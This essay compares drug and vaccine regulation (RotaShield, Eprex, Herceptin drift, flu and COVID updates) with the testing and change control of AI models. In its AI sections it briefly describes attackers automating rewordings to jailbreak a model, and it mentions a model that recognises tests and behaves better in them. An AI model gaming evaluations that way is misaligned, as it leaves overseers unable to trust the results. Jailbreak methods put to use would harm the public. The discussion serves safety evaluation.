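CDC therefore turned to medical records. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Records from Minnesota showed a similar rate after vaccination. In July, CDC recommended pausing vaccination, although it considered none of this evidence conclusive. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting for better data would do little harm.

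Two larger investigations confirmed that the risk was 20 to 30 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose. The five cases in the earlier trials had all followed a second or third dose, so those trials had given little sign that the danger came mainly after the first. In October 1999, CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine.

Researchers went on arguing about the size of the risk. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, compare the estimates presented at a workshop in 2001:

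| Evidence | Vaccinated infants per extra case |
|---|---|
| CDC's first estimate | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Infants in hospital with intussusception in 19 states | 4,670 to 9,474 |
| Records from ten managed-care organisations | 11,073 |
| Trends in hospital admissions, 10 states | 66,000 to 302,000 |
| Trends in hospital admissions, 20 states | 13,500 to 31,500 |
| Expert panel's consensus | About 10,000 (5,000 to 12,000) |

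Some researchers suggested, based on the studies of hospital admissions, that RotaShield had just brought forward cases that would have happened anyway. The panel found this intriguing but unproven. Only about 13 per cent of infants had received the vaccine. If it caused one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and about one infant in 2,600 normally had the condition, total cases would have risen by about 3 per cent, which would be hard to detect because admissions vary from year to year.

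### Whether the withdrawal cost lives

The vaccine would probably have prevented more deaths than it caused, even in the United States. If four million babies a year had received it, it would have caused about 400 extra cases of bowel obstruction. About 0.3 per cent of children with the condition die in rich countries, so the vaccine would have caused about one death a year, compared with the 20 to 40 caused by rotavirus. But the CDC explains that American doctors believed they could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving children fluids. The vaccine, meanwhile, was causing a serious condition that often required surgery in healthy infants.

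The balance of benefit and harm favoured the vaccine far more in poor countries. Rotavirus killed about 452,000 children a year worldwide, or roughly 350 of every 100,000 born. If RotaShield had prevented half of those deaths, it would have saved about 170 children per 100,000 vaccinated and caused about ten bowel obstructions. Even at a 54 per cent fatality rate, the highest that Peter and Myers report for developing countries, those obstructions would have killed five or six children.

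CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged in 1999 that the decision to withdraw the recommendation might not apply where the disease was a heavier burden. Poor countries still did not adopt the vaccine. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* attributes this to political and ethical considerations and a lack of data on how well the vaccine worked there. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) describes the withdrawal as a setback for efforts to reduce deaths from diarrhoea, and notes that some commentators thought the vaccine's risk should have counted for little compared with those deaths.

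No successor reached the market until early 2005, when GlaxoSmithKline launched Rotarix in Mexico, and more than two million children died of rotavirus in the meantime. RotaShield would have saved only some of them, because new vaccines usually take years to reach the poorest countries, and nobody knew how well it worked there. But the critics were right that a risk too high for American infants could have been well worth taking elsewhere.

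### The trials required of its successors

Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield failed. Merck then had to show before approval that RotaTeq did not carry the same risk. Its trial began in 2001 and involved more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and completed this follow-up for more than 99.9 per cent of the infants.

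The planners started with 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, and expected only about eight cases of intussusception in the weeks after vaccination. If the results were too uncertain, they could add infants in groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000. The trial would succeed only if the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk was no higher than 10. With eight cases, this meant that no more than four could be in vaccinated infants.

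An independent board also checked after every confirmed case whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo. It could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the excess among vaccinated infants became statistically significant, for example with six cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group. A separate check covered the seven days after each dose, because a cluster is easier to detect in a short period when few cases would normally occur.

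Heyse and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, simulated how these rules would perform. A harmless vaccine had a 94 per cent chance of passing, and a vaccine like RotaShield had at least an 85 per cent chance of triggering an early stop. The second figure may be optimistic because the simulation used the relative risks CDC had measured, which amount to about four or five extra cases per 10,000 infants at the normal rate the planners assumed. A vaccine that caused only one extra case per 10,000 would have been harder to detect.

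The trial had to enroll one extra group of infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo within 42 days of a dose. The relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. One extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants would have meant a relative risk of about 1.7, which is well within that interval, so the trial could not rule out a harm of that size.

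The evidence was more reassuring for the weeks after the first dose, when RotaShield was most dangerous. RotaTeq's American label lists no cases among vaccinated infants in that period. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk was therefore 3/34,035, or about one in 11,000. One of the largest vaccine trials ever run before approval had only just ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's.

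GlaxoSmithKline's trial of Rotarix had a similar result. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (2006) reports six cases with the vaccine and seven with placebo among 63,225 infants.

Both vaccines turned out to carry a small risk. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* puts the risk at one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, based on monitoring after approval in high- and middle-income countries. At that rate, each trial would have included less than one extra case on average. Health authorities kept both vaccines in use because the benefits were much larger than the risk.

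### What 10,000 clean tests say about an AI model

An AI developer can run 10,000 test prompts in far less time than doctors need to recruit 10,000 infants. But if the model fails none of them, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that is:

100,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 30,000 failures a day

To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, and a reliable way to grade every answer.

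Even this calculation gives too low an upper limit if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 prompts consist of 100 rewordings of each of 100 questions, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question. The developer has then run only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit is 3 per cent.

The prompts also have to be a fair sample of real use. Vaccine researchers can recruit infants who resemble those who will later get the vaccine, but a fair sample is harder to get for AI models because some users try to make them fail. Suppose each rewording of a dangerous request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past a model's safeguards. An attacker whose software tries 30,000 rewordings has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then publish it, and it will probably work for other people because every copy of the model has the same weights.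 If one in 1,000 of the day's 100 million uses repeated it, there would be 100,000 failures, more than three times the supposed upper limit.

Developers therefore also pay experts to attack their models. This shows roughly how much effort a successful attack takes, but not how often the model fails in ordinary use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would undermine both kinds of evidence.

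### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

A developer can run the same prompt 500 times, whereas doctors cannot vaccinate the same infant 500 times to measure that infant's risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such repetition to predict failures that a small test would not show. They measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that does not produce the behaviour on the first try might still have a 2 per cent chance of producing it on each new try.

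The riskiest prompts in a large collection are worse than the riskiest in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a pattern. Take the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability, −ln *p*, which gets smaller as the probability rises. For the riskiest prompts, it shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extended it to larger numbers. If a test of 1,000 prompts showed the value halving, for example, the forecast would be:

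| Riskiest prompt in every | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03 per cent | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8 per cent | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14 per cent | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37 per cent | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see few failures or none, and might miss how fast the risk was growing.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent.

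The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives the developer false confidence.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful text, which software can calculate without generating any answers. But a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with generated answers, the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time that the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also forecast fairly accurately how often models with different instructions would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may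 not match what a model would do in practice.

Jones and colleagues never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in prompts. A developer who runs 10,000 tests and expects 100 million uses on the first day needs a forecast across a ten-thousandfold increase. The researchers expect the pattern to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, so the method does not cover attackers who learn from each refusal. It is most useful for forecasting ordinary use, where a developer can draw test prompts from past conversations and update the forecast as new ones arrive.

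### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

Counting a model's bad answers does not show whether they help anyone do harm. Researchers can study that directly with a randomised trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in dual-use biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who judged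 the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI, but it could not rule out an increase in the success rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent.

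The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group.

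Other results suggest that AI helped a little. More people with AI than without it reached almost every intermediate step, and 69 per cent of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

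The models had scored well on biology benchmarks, but participants struggled to get reliable help from them. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners did not always notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A regulator who relied on the benchmarks alone would probably have overestimated how much these models helped beginners.

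The trial provides much weaker evidence about later models. A vaccine stays the same during a four-year trial, but OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during these eight weeks, and the participants received them partway through. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, even for the models they tested. The result is for average beginners, while the greatest danger may come from a few unusually capable people. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

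A new trial could reuse the tasks and scoring, and count intermediate steps so that a low completion rate would not waste most of the data. It would still be slow compared with AI development. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and in that time a company would often have the tested model's successor ready.

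## Approving a change to how a biologic or vaccine is made

Makers of biologics often change their processes to increase output, make a product keep longer or meet new rules, but their trial results come from the product of the old process. No company could repeat a trial like Merck's for RotaTeq, which took about four years and involved some 68,000 infants, every time it bought a larger tank or replaced an ingredient. To keep relying on the earlier results, a company has to show comparability between the old product and the new one.

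### Comparing batches before and after the change

ICH's guideline Q5E, which the European Medicines Agency adopted in December 2004, describes how to make the comparison. The company first works out which later production steps and product properties the change could affect. It then looks for tests likely to reveal those effects, which may not be the tests it already runs. For example, a new purification step may let through proteins that the existing impurity test cannot detect. Some differences appear only in storage. Every other test can miss a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme that starts to break the product down months later.

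The company decides how close the results must be before it sees them. It then makes batches with the new process, at full commercial scale if the product is already on sale, and compares them with earlier batches. Under Q5E, the comparison can end in five ways:

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | The products are comparable |
| Apparently highly similar, but the tests could miss differences that matter | Better laboratory tests, or studies in animals or people |
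| Highly similar, with some differences that experience and data show to be harmless | The products are comparable |
| Highly similar, with differences that might do harm | Studies in animals or people, because more laboratory work is unlikely to settle the question |
| Not highly similar | The products are not comparable |

"Highly similar" allows for some differences, because batches from the old process already differ from one another. But to show comparability, the company must already know enough about how the product's measured properties relate to its effect on patients to predict that any remaining differences are harmless. FDA can approve a drug without anyone knowing how it works, but that ignorance is a bigger problem when the process changes, because the company cannot tell which differences matter.

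Release tests can miss a real change even when every batch passes. Suppose an antibody's earlier batches had an average potency of 100, with a standard deviation of 4, and the company accepts anything within three standard deviations:

100 ± 3 × 4 = 88 to 112

Three batches from a new process measure 109, 110 and 111, so all three pass. But if nothing had changed, the average of three batches would have a standard error of 4/√3, or about 2.3. The new average is:

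(110 − 100) ÷ 2.3 ≈ 4.3 standard errors above the old one

That would happen by chance about one time in 130,000, so the new process almost certainly makes a stronger product. Under Q5E, results that are within the limits but off the historical trend may need further study. The guideline also discourages companies from widening their limits after a change.

If a manufacturing change makes an antibody more potent, the old trials do not show what it does at the same dose. A change that brings a significant benefit may therefore leave the new product not comparable with the old one. Regulators can still accept the new product, and Q5E advises the company to consult them.

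Small differences can also add up unnoticed if a company compares each process only with the one before it. Q5E therefore recommends that companies look for drift across several changes, and suggests comparing new batches with those from the main trials.

When laboratory tests leave doubt, the next step is often a small study in people. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Comparability of Biotechnology-Derived Medicinal Products After a Change* (2007) accepts, in principle, a study in which each volunteer receives one dose of each version at different times. Results vary less within one person than between people, so a difference between the versions is easier to see. Researchers also choose a dose at which the response rises steeply with dose, because a small difference then has a visible effect. If blood measurements cannot settle the question, the company has to run a trial of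 the treatment's effect, with the largest acceptable difference fixed in advance.

The guideline lists circumstances that make a change riskier. Patients are more likely to develop antibodies against a drug if they receive it repeatedly under the skin than if they receive a single dose into a vein. The consequences can be severe if the drug resembles one of the body's own proteins, because the antibodies may attack that protein as well.

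### What a company has to tell FDA

FDA (2004) requires manufacturers to assess how each change affects a product's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency. How much notice the agency needs depends on how likely the change is to harm the product, as FDA's *Changes to an Approved Application for Specified Biotechnology and Specified Synthetic Biological Products* explains:

| Potential for harm | Example | When the company can sell the changed product |
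|---|---|---|
| Substantial | A new master cell bank | After FDA approves the change |
| Moderate | Equipment of a similar but not identical design | 30 days after FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects |
| Moderate, in certain cases | An additional release test | As soon as FDA receives the application |
| Minimal | A longer shelf life, supported by an approved testing plan | At once, with a description in the next annual report |

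The faster routes carry a commercial risk. If FDA later rejects a change, it can order the company to stop distributing products made with that change, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

A company that expects to make a change can also agree with FDA in advance on how to test it. FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) describes a comparability protocol as a comprehensive plan for assessing the effect of a proposed change. The plan names the tests and the results that would count as success, and FDA reviews it as carefully as a major change. If the company later makes the change and gets those results, it can usually report the change in a lower category. Setting the criteria in advance prevents the company from choosing them to suit its results, but the protocol covers only changes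 and effects that somebody has foreseen. FDA has adapted this kind of protocol for AI in medical devices.

The reporting categories have a similar weakness. The company and FDA must judge how dangerous a change could be before they have much evidence about it, and even a change meant to improve safety can turn out to be dangerous.

### Eprex and the rubber stoppers

Eprex is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States, largely to people with kidney disease, who often have too little of the hormone. The company originally stabilised the drug with albumin, a protein from human blood. In 1998 it replaced the albumin in most countries with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like chemical, because blood products could in theory transmit infections.

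Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the drug and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped producing red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they needed transfusions. Doctors had linked only three cases to manufactured erythropoietin in the decade after its introduction in 1989. Boven, Stryker and colleagues counted 206 cases reported by June 2004 among kidney patients taking Eprex (*The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, 2005).

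Johnson & Johnson, which funded that study, found nothing wrong with how it made the protein. But an experimental chromatography test showed extra substances in some prefilled syringes. They came from the uncoated rubber stoppers, and the polysorbate had apparently drawn them out. In mice, injecting these substances with an egg protein strengthened the immune response to that protein. The company had used rubber stoppers in its syringes since 1994, four years before cases began to rise, so the problem seems to have come from combining them with the new stabiliser.

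Boven and colleagues compared the different forms of Eprex that kidney patients injected under the skin between 2001 and 2003:

| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years of use | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 142 | 308,232 | 4.61 |
| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 38,608 | 0.26 |
| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 27,794 | 0.36 |
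| Albumin | 2 | 42,305 | 0.47 |

The rate was 17 times higher with uncoated stoppers than with coated ones. Because there was only one case with coated stoppers, the 95 per cent interval runs from 3 to 707. Another 26 patients had used more than one form, and the researchers counted them all under uncoated stoppers. That choice favoured their hypothesis, but the rate was still 15 times higher without those patients.

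Some researchers suspected the polysorbate itself, which can form tiny clusters around erythropoietin molecules. The table is evidence against that. There was one case among people who used polysorbate vials and one among those with coated stoppers. At the rate for uncoated stoppers, there would have been about 13 and 18.

Heat is harder to rule out. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes a competing proposal that the new formula was less stable than the old one at high temperatures. Johnson & Johnson improved refrigeration while it was introducing coated stoppers, so the effects of the two measures are difficult to separate. Heat also made more material leach from the rubber. HSA's *Increase in antibody mediated pure red cell aplasia (PRCA) cases*, a notice from Singapore's medicines regulator, lists poor refrigeration among the possible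 causes and reports a later rise in cases there, which uncoated stoppers can hardly explain. *Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities (IIRMIs) Synergize to Break*, a study in mice, describes the exact combination of causes as unresolved. The stoppers probably explain most of the worldwide increase, but not every case.

In December 2002, European authorities told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients, and from April 2003 its manufacturer supplied only syringes with coated stoppers. According to *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta*, pure red cell aplasia became rare after that.

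An ordinary trial before the change would probably have missed the problem. At 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years, researchers would have had to follow about 6,500 patients for a year to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Laboratory tests could have detected the rubber compounds, but only if someone had thought to look for them and known they could affect the immune system.

Syringes were also a problem with HX575, another company's version of erythropoietin. *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa* describes a trial that ended early after two patients developed blocking antibodies. Investigators found unusually high levels of clumped protein in a few syringes. Tungsten from the pins used to shape the glass probably caused the clumping.

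### Myozyme and the larger tank

In the Eprex case, nobody recognised an important difference soon enough. With Myozyme, FDA did find a difference, but nobody could say how much it mattered. Myozyme replaces an enzyme that people with Pompe disease lack. Without it, a form of stored sugar builds up in their muscles. In babies with severe Pompe disease, the buildup damages the heart and, if untreated, usually kills them in the first year or so.

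BioCentury's *A liter dissimilar* (2008) reports that in April 2006 FDA approved the enzyme Myozyme made in a 160-litre tank, while its European counterpart approved the enzyme made in a 2,000-litre tank. The manufacturer, Genzyme, then asked FDA to accept the product of the larger tank as well, because the smaller one could not meet demand.

FDA refused in April 2008. Genzyme (2008) told patients that the agency had compared the biochemical properties of Myozyme from the smaller and larger tanks and decided that they were different products. Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* attributes the decision to differences in their carbohydrates. The concern was reasonable, because cells use sugars on the enzyme to take it in. Genzyme replied that hundreds of patients elsewhere were already using the product from the larger tank, and that it was safe and effective.

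Genzyme now had to apply for a separate licence. It had tested the 2,000-litre product in 60 people with the later-onset form of the disease and given 30 others a placebo. Kammerman (2008), who reviewed the results for FDA in *Statistical Comments*, reported that people on the enzyme could on average walk 25 metres further in six minutes than at the start of the trial, while those on placebo walked 3 metres less. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups was 2 to 54 metres.

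Kammerman doubted the strength of this result. Genzyme had changed its main measure during the trial and some of its statistical methods after seeing the data. A test that reflected how patients had been assigned to the two groups gave a p-value of 0.06, just missing the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence that the enzyme helped breathing was stronger. But the trial compared the larger tank's product with a placebo, so it could not show whether that product worked as well as the smaller tank's.

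While the application was pending, American patients under 18 kept receiving the 160-litre product and others could get the 2,000-litre one through a temporary access programme, according to AMDA's *Myozyme 2000 L Supply Update US Version January 2009* (2009). FDA approved the 2,000-litre product in 2010 as Lumizyme. Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease* reports that the approval did not cover infants or children under eight, because Genzyme had no controlled trials of Lumizyme in them.

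Genzyme later moved to a 4,000-litre tank. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015) explains that European regulators accepted the 4,000-litre product for patients of all ages because physical and chemical tests showed that it was comparable with the previous one. For the American market, Genzyme started a trial comparing the 160-litre and 4,000-litre products in babies. It planned to recruit 24 but had enrolled four when FDA decided, on 1 August 2014, that the two products were biochemically and clinically comparable. Genzyme then stopped the trial, with too few babies enrolled to support any conclusion.

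The two regulators faced different decisions in 2006 and 2008. Europe approved the 2,000-litre product from the start, so it did not have to decide whether that product could replace an earlier one on its market. FDA's 2014 finding does not show that it was wrong in 2008, because in 2014 it was judging a product from a different tank and had six more years of experience. FDA's caution was defensible for babies, who had the most to lose from a weaker enzyme, but it left the company with two supply chains for what may have been the same treatment.

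### Herceptin's drifting sugars

Trastuzumab, sold as Herceptin, is an antibody against a type of breast cancer whose cells carry large amounts of a protein called HER2. It interferes with the cancer cells' growth signals and attracts immune cells that kill them. Antibodies that lack a sugar called fucose attract these immune cells more strongly.

Samsung Bioepis, a Korean company, was developing a biosimilar of Herceptin, so it bought Herceptin over several years to measure what it had to match. *Drifts in ADCC-related quality attributes of Herceptin®* (2017) reports measurements of up to 103 lots. Lots that expired before August 2018 were very consistent. In later lots, the share of antibodies without fucose fell below the earlier range, and the antibodies became less able to trigger cell killing. They still bound to HER2 and slowed cell growth as before, so tests of those properties alone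 would not have detected the change. Among American lots expiring from June 2019, another sugar pattern became more common and cell-killing activity rose again. Lee of Samsung Bioepis later reported that tests on up to 154 lots showed the properties had returned to their earlier levels.

Some of the weaker Herceptin lots happened to go to patients in Samsung Bioepis's trial, which compared its biosimilar with Herceptin in 875 women. After treatment and surgery, doctors found no remaining invasive cancer in the breast in 51.7 per cent of women on the biosimilar and 42.0 per cent of those on Herceptin. Pivot, Pegram and colleagues (2019) suspected in *Three-year follow-up from a phase 3 study of SB3 (a trastuzumab biosimilar)* that the weaker lots had contributed to the gap. They classed 13 of the trial's 25 Herceptin lots as drifted, eight based on laboratory results and five based on expiry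 dates alone.

Longer follow-up gave more reason for concern. Pivot, Pegram and colleagues (2022), in *Final survival analysis of a phase 3 study comparing SB3 (trastuzumab biosimilar)*, followed 271 of the women on Herceptin for a median of 68 months:

| Herceptin received before surgery | Women | Cancer returned or progressed, or patient died | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vials from drifted lots | 107 | 19 (17.8%) | 9 (8.4%) |
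| At least one vial from a drifted lot | 164 | 48 (29.3%) | 29 (17.7%) |

The researchers estimated that women who had received a drifted vial had 3.87 times the death rate of the others (95 per cent interval 1.37 to 10.93). Women on the biosimilar did about as well as those who had received only normal Herceptin.

These figures are too weak to show that the drift killed anyone. The researchers planned the comparison after the trial, and nobody had randomly assigned women to drifted or normal lots. The lot a woman received depended on where and when she was treated, and a single drifted vial put her in the drifted group. The estimated rate of cancer returning, progressing or causing death was 5.3 times as high in the drifted group after three years, but only 2.6 times as high in the final analysis, which included more women. Some of the researchers also worked for Samsung Bioepis, which had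 a commercial interest in the result. Still, the difference is in the direction expected from the biology, and it is large enough that it deserved a proper study.

*The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, a 2026 article, says that biosimilar developers, not routine surveillance, discovered the drift in Herceptin's quality. Doctors had little chance of noticing it because breast cancer often returns after treatment, so no single relapse would have looked unusual. European and American regulators noted the variation when they reviewed the biosimilar, according to Pink Sheet's *Samsung Bioepis Data Suggest Clinical Impact From Herceptin Product Quality Drift*.

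Drift of this kind does not always happen. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* cites Remicade and Humira, whose quality stayed the same through many changes in manufacturing site and scale. It also describes shifts in the sugars of MabThera and Enbrel that had no clinical effect. But *Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®* found a similar problem in another breast cancer antibody sold in China in 2020 and 2021. A regulator cannot tell in advance which of these shifts will matter without evidence linking a particular sugar pattern to patients' outcomes.

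### Why influenza vaccines change every year without a new trial

Makers of influenza vaccine change the active ingredient itself, often every year, and FDA does not ask for a new efficacy trial. The virus's surface proteins mutate, so antibodies against last year's strains may not recognise this year's. Each February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter, leaving manufacturers about six months to produce the vaccine. A trial would have to run through the winter, so its results would arrive when the vaccine was nearly due for replacement.

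To update a flu vaccine for a new strain, manufacturers start with a new seed virus, then grow, inactivate and purify it by the same process as before. They intend the new ingredient to be different, so this is not comparability in the sense of Q5E. Laboratories confirm that the vaccine contains the right strain and measure haemagglutinin, the surface protein that provokes most of the useful antibodies. A standard dose contains 15 micrograms of it for each strain. FDA treats the new vaccine as a change to an existing licence.

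Prior knowledge supports this shortcut. Manufacturers have used much the same processes for decades with many different strains, and researchers have tested some of the resulting vaccines in efficacy trials. The dose of protein predicts antibody levels reasonably well, and antibody levels roughly predict protection. A person whose blood serum still blocks the virus after being diluted 40-fold has about half the usual risk of infection.

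Despite the prediction, the vaccine may not match the strains that end up circulating. CDC's estimates of its effectiveness have ranged from about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the year. Until the mid-2010s, the EU required a trial of each year's vaccine in about 50 younger and 50 older adults. That was too few people to measure effectiveness against illness or rule out uncommon side effects.

A new strain can also change a vaccine's safety, as Australia discovered in 2010. Several in every thousand young children who received CSL's updated influenza vaccine had seizures brought on by fever, and the government suspended influenza vaccination for children under five. CSL had made no major change to its process. Its later laboratory work suggested that its usual detergent treatment had broken up the new strains less completely, leaving viral material that triggered fever and that haemagglutinin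 measurements could not have detected.

A company with a new process cannot rely on the record of the old one. Moderna tested an influenza vaccine based on messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein, in about 40,000 adults aged 50 or over. In February 2026, FDA refused to review the application, objecting that the trial had compared the vaccine with a standard-dose one although a stronger type was available for people over 65. FDA agreed to review it about a week later, after Moderna proposed a further study in older people.

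### The dispute over updated COVID-19 vaccines

FDA initially treated updated COVID-19 vaccines much like influenza vaccines. For the 2023 and 2024 versions, the agency relied on manufacturing data, evidence that the new vaccines produced antibodies against recent strains, and the 2020 trials of the original messenger RNA vaccines, which had involved more than 70,000 people.

In May 2025, Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's vaccine centre, and Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced a stricter policy for Covid-19 vaccines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. FDA would still accept antibody results as sufficient evidence for people over 65 and for younger people with a condition that raised their risk. For healthy people under 65, it expected to require randomised trials showing that a vaccine prevented illness. That August, FDA approved vaccines for the 2025–26 season only for the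 older and higher-risk groups. Pfizer's, for example, was approved for everyone aged 65 or over and for people aged 5 to 64 with at least one such condition.

Prasad and Makary had a reasonable argument about the old trials. Most participants in 2020 had never been infected, but by 2025 nearly everyone had been infected, vaccinated or both, so even a perfect copy of the original vaccine would no longer provide the benefit those trials measured. An antibody test can show that an updated vaccine resembles its predecessor, but not how much a healthy 40-year-old still gains from either. Antibody levels also predict the risk of infection in the following months better than they predict the risk of severe illness.

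Critics replied that observational studies could estimate the current benefit. CDC, for instance, estimated that the 2024–25 vaccines reduced adults' visits to emergency departments and urgent-care clinics for COVID-19 by 33 per cent. Such studies are less reliable than trials, because people who choose vaccination may differ from those who don't. But trials must be very large to detect a reduction in rare outcomes. If 2 per cent of healthy adults would fall ill within six months and a vaccine halved that risk, a trial with about 2,350 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If only two in 10,000 would need hospital treatment, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a halving of that risk.

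A single trial could therefore show FDA how well these vaccines now prevent ordinary illness in healthy people, and the agency could rely on that result for several later strains, as it does with influenza. Requiring a trial for every strain would be much harder to justify, because another strain would often have replaced the one in the vaccine by the time the results arrived.

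## Approving a change to an AI model

AI developers change their products far more often than drug companies do. In its first year, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. No developer could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every update, so somebody has to decide when the results for an old version still apply to a new one. The FDA already has rules for this for medical devices that contain AI, and the EU has them for the most advanced general-purpose models.

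### Change plans for AI medical devices

FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most do one narrow job, such as looking for signs of a stroke in brain scans. A manufacturer can often improve its software by retraining it on data from new patients, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to approve planned changes together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make them later without a new application.

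It describes them in a predetermined change control plan, which works much like a comparability protocol for a biologic. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. For software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, they might contain the following:

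| Part of the plan | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Lists each planned change | Retrain the software to read images from a second make of X-ray machine |
| Modification protocol | Sets out the data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Test it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and require it to find at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs |
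| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests control the risks | Retraining might make results worse on the first make of machine, so test both |

The December 2024 version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains which changes the agency will accept. FDA wants a plan to contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples include retraining the model to improve accuracy, adding new sources of the same kind of input, and using the device in a particular group within the original patient population. The device must keep its intended use. FDA will also consider software that updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what it can change.

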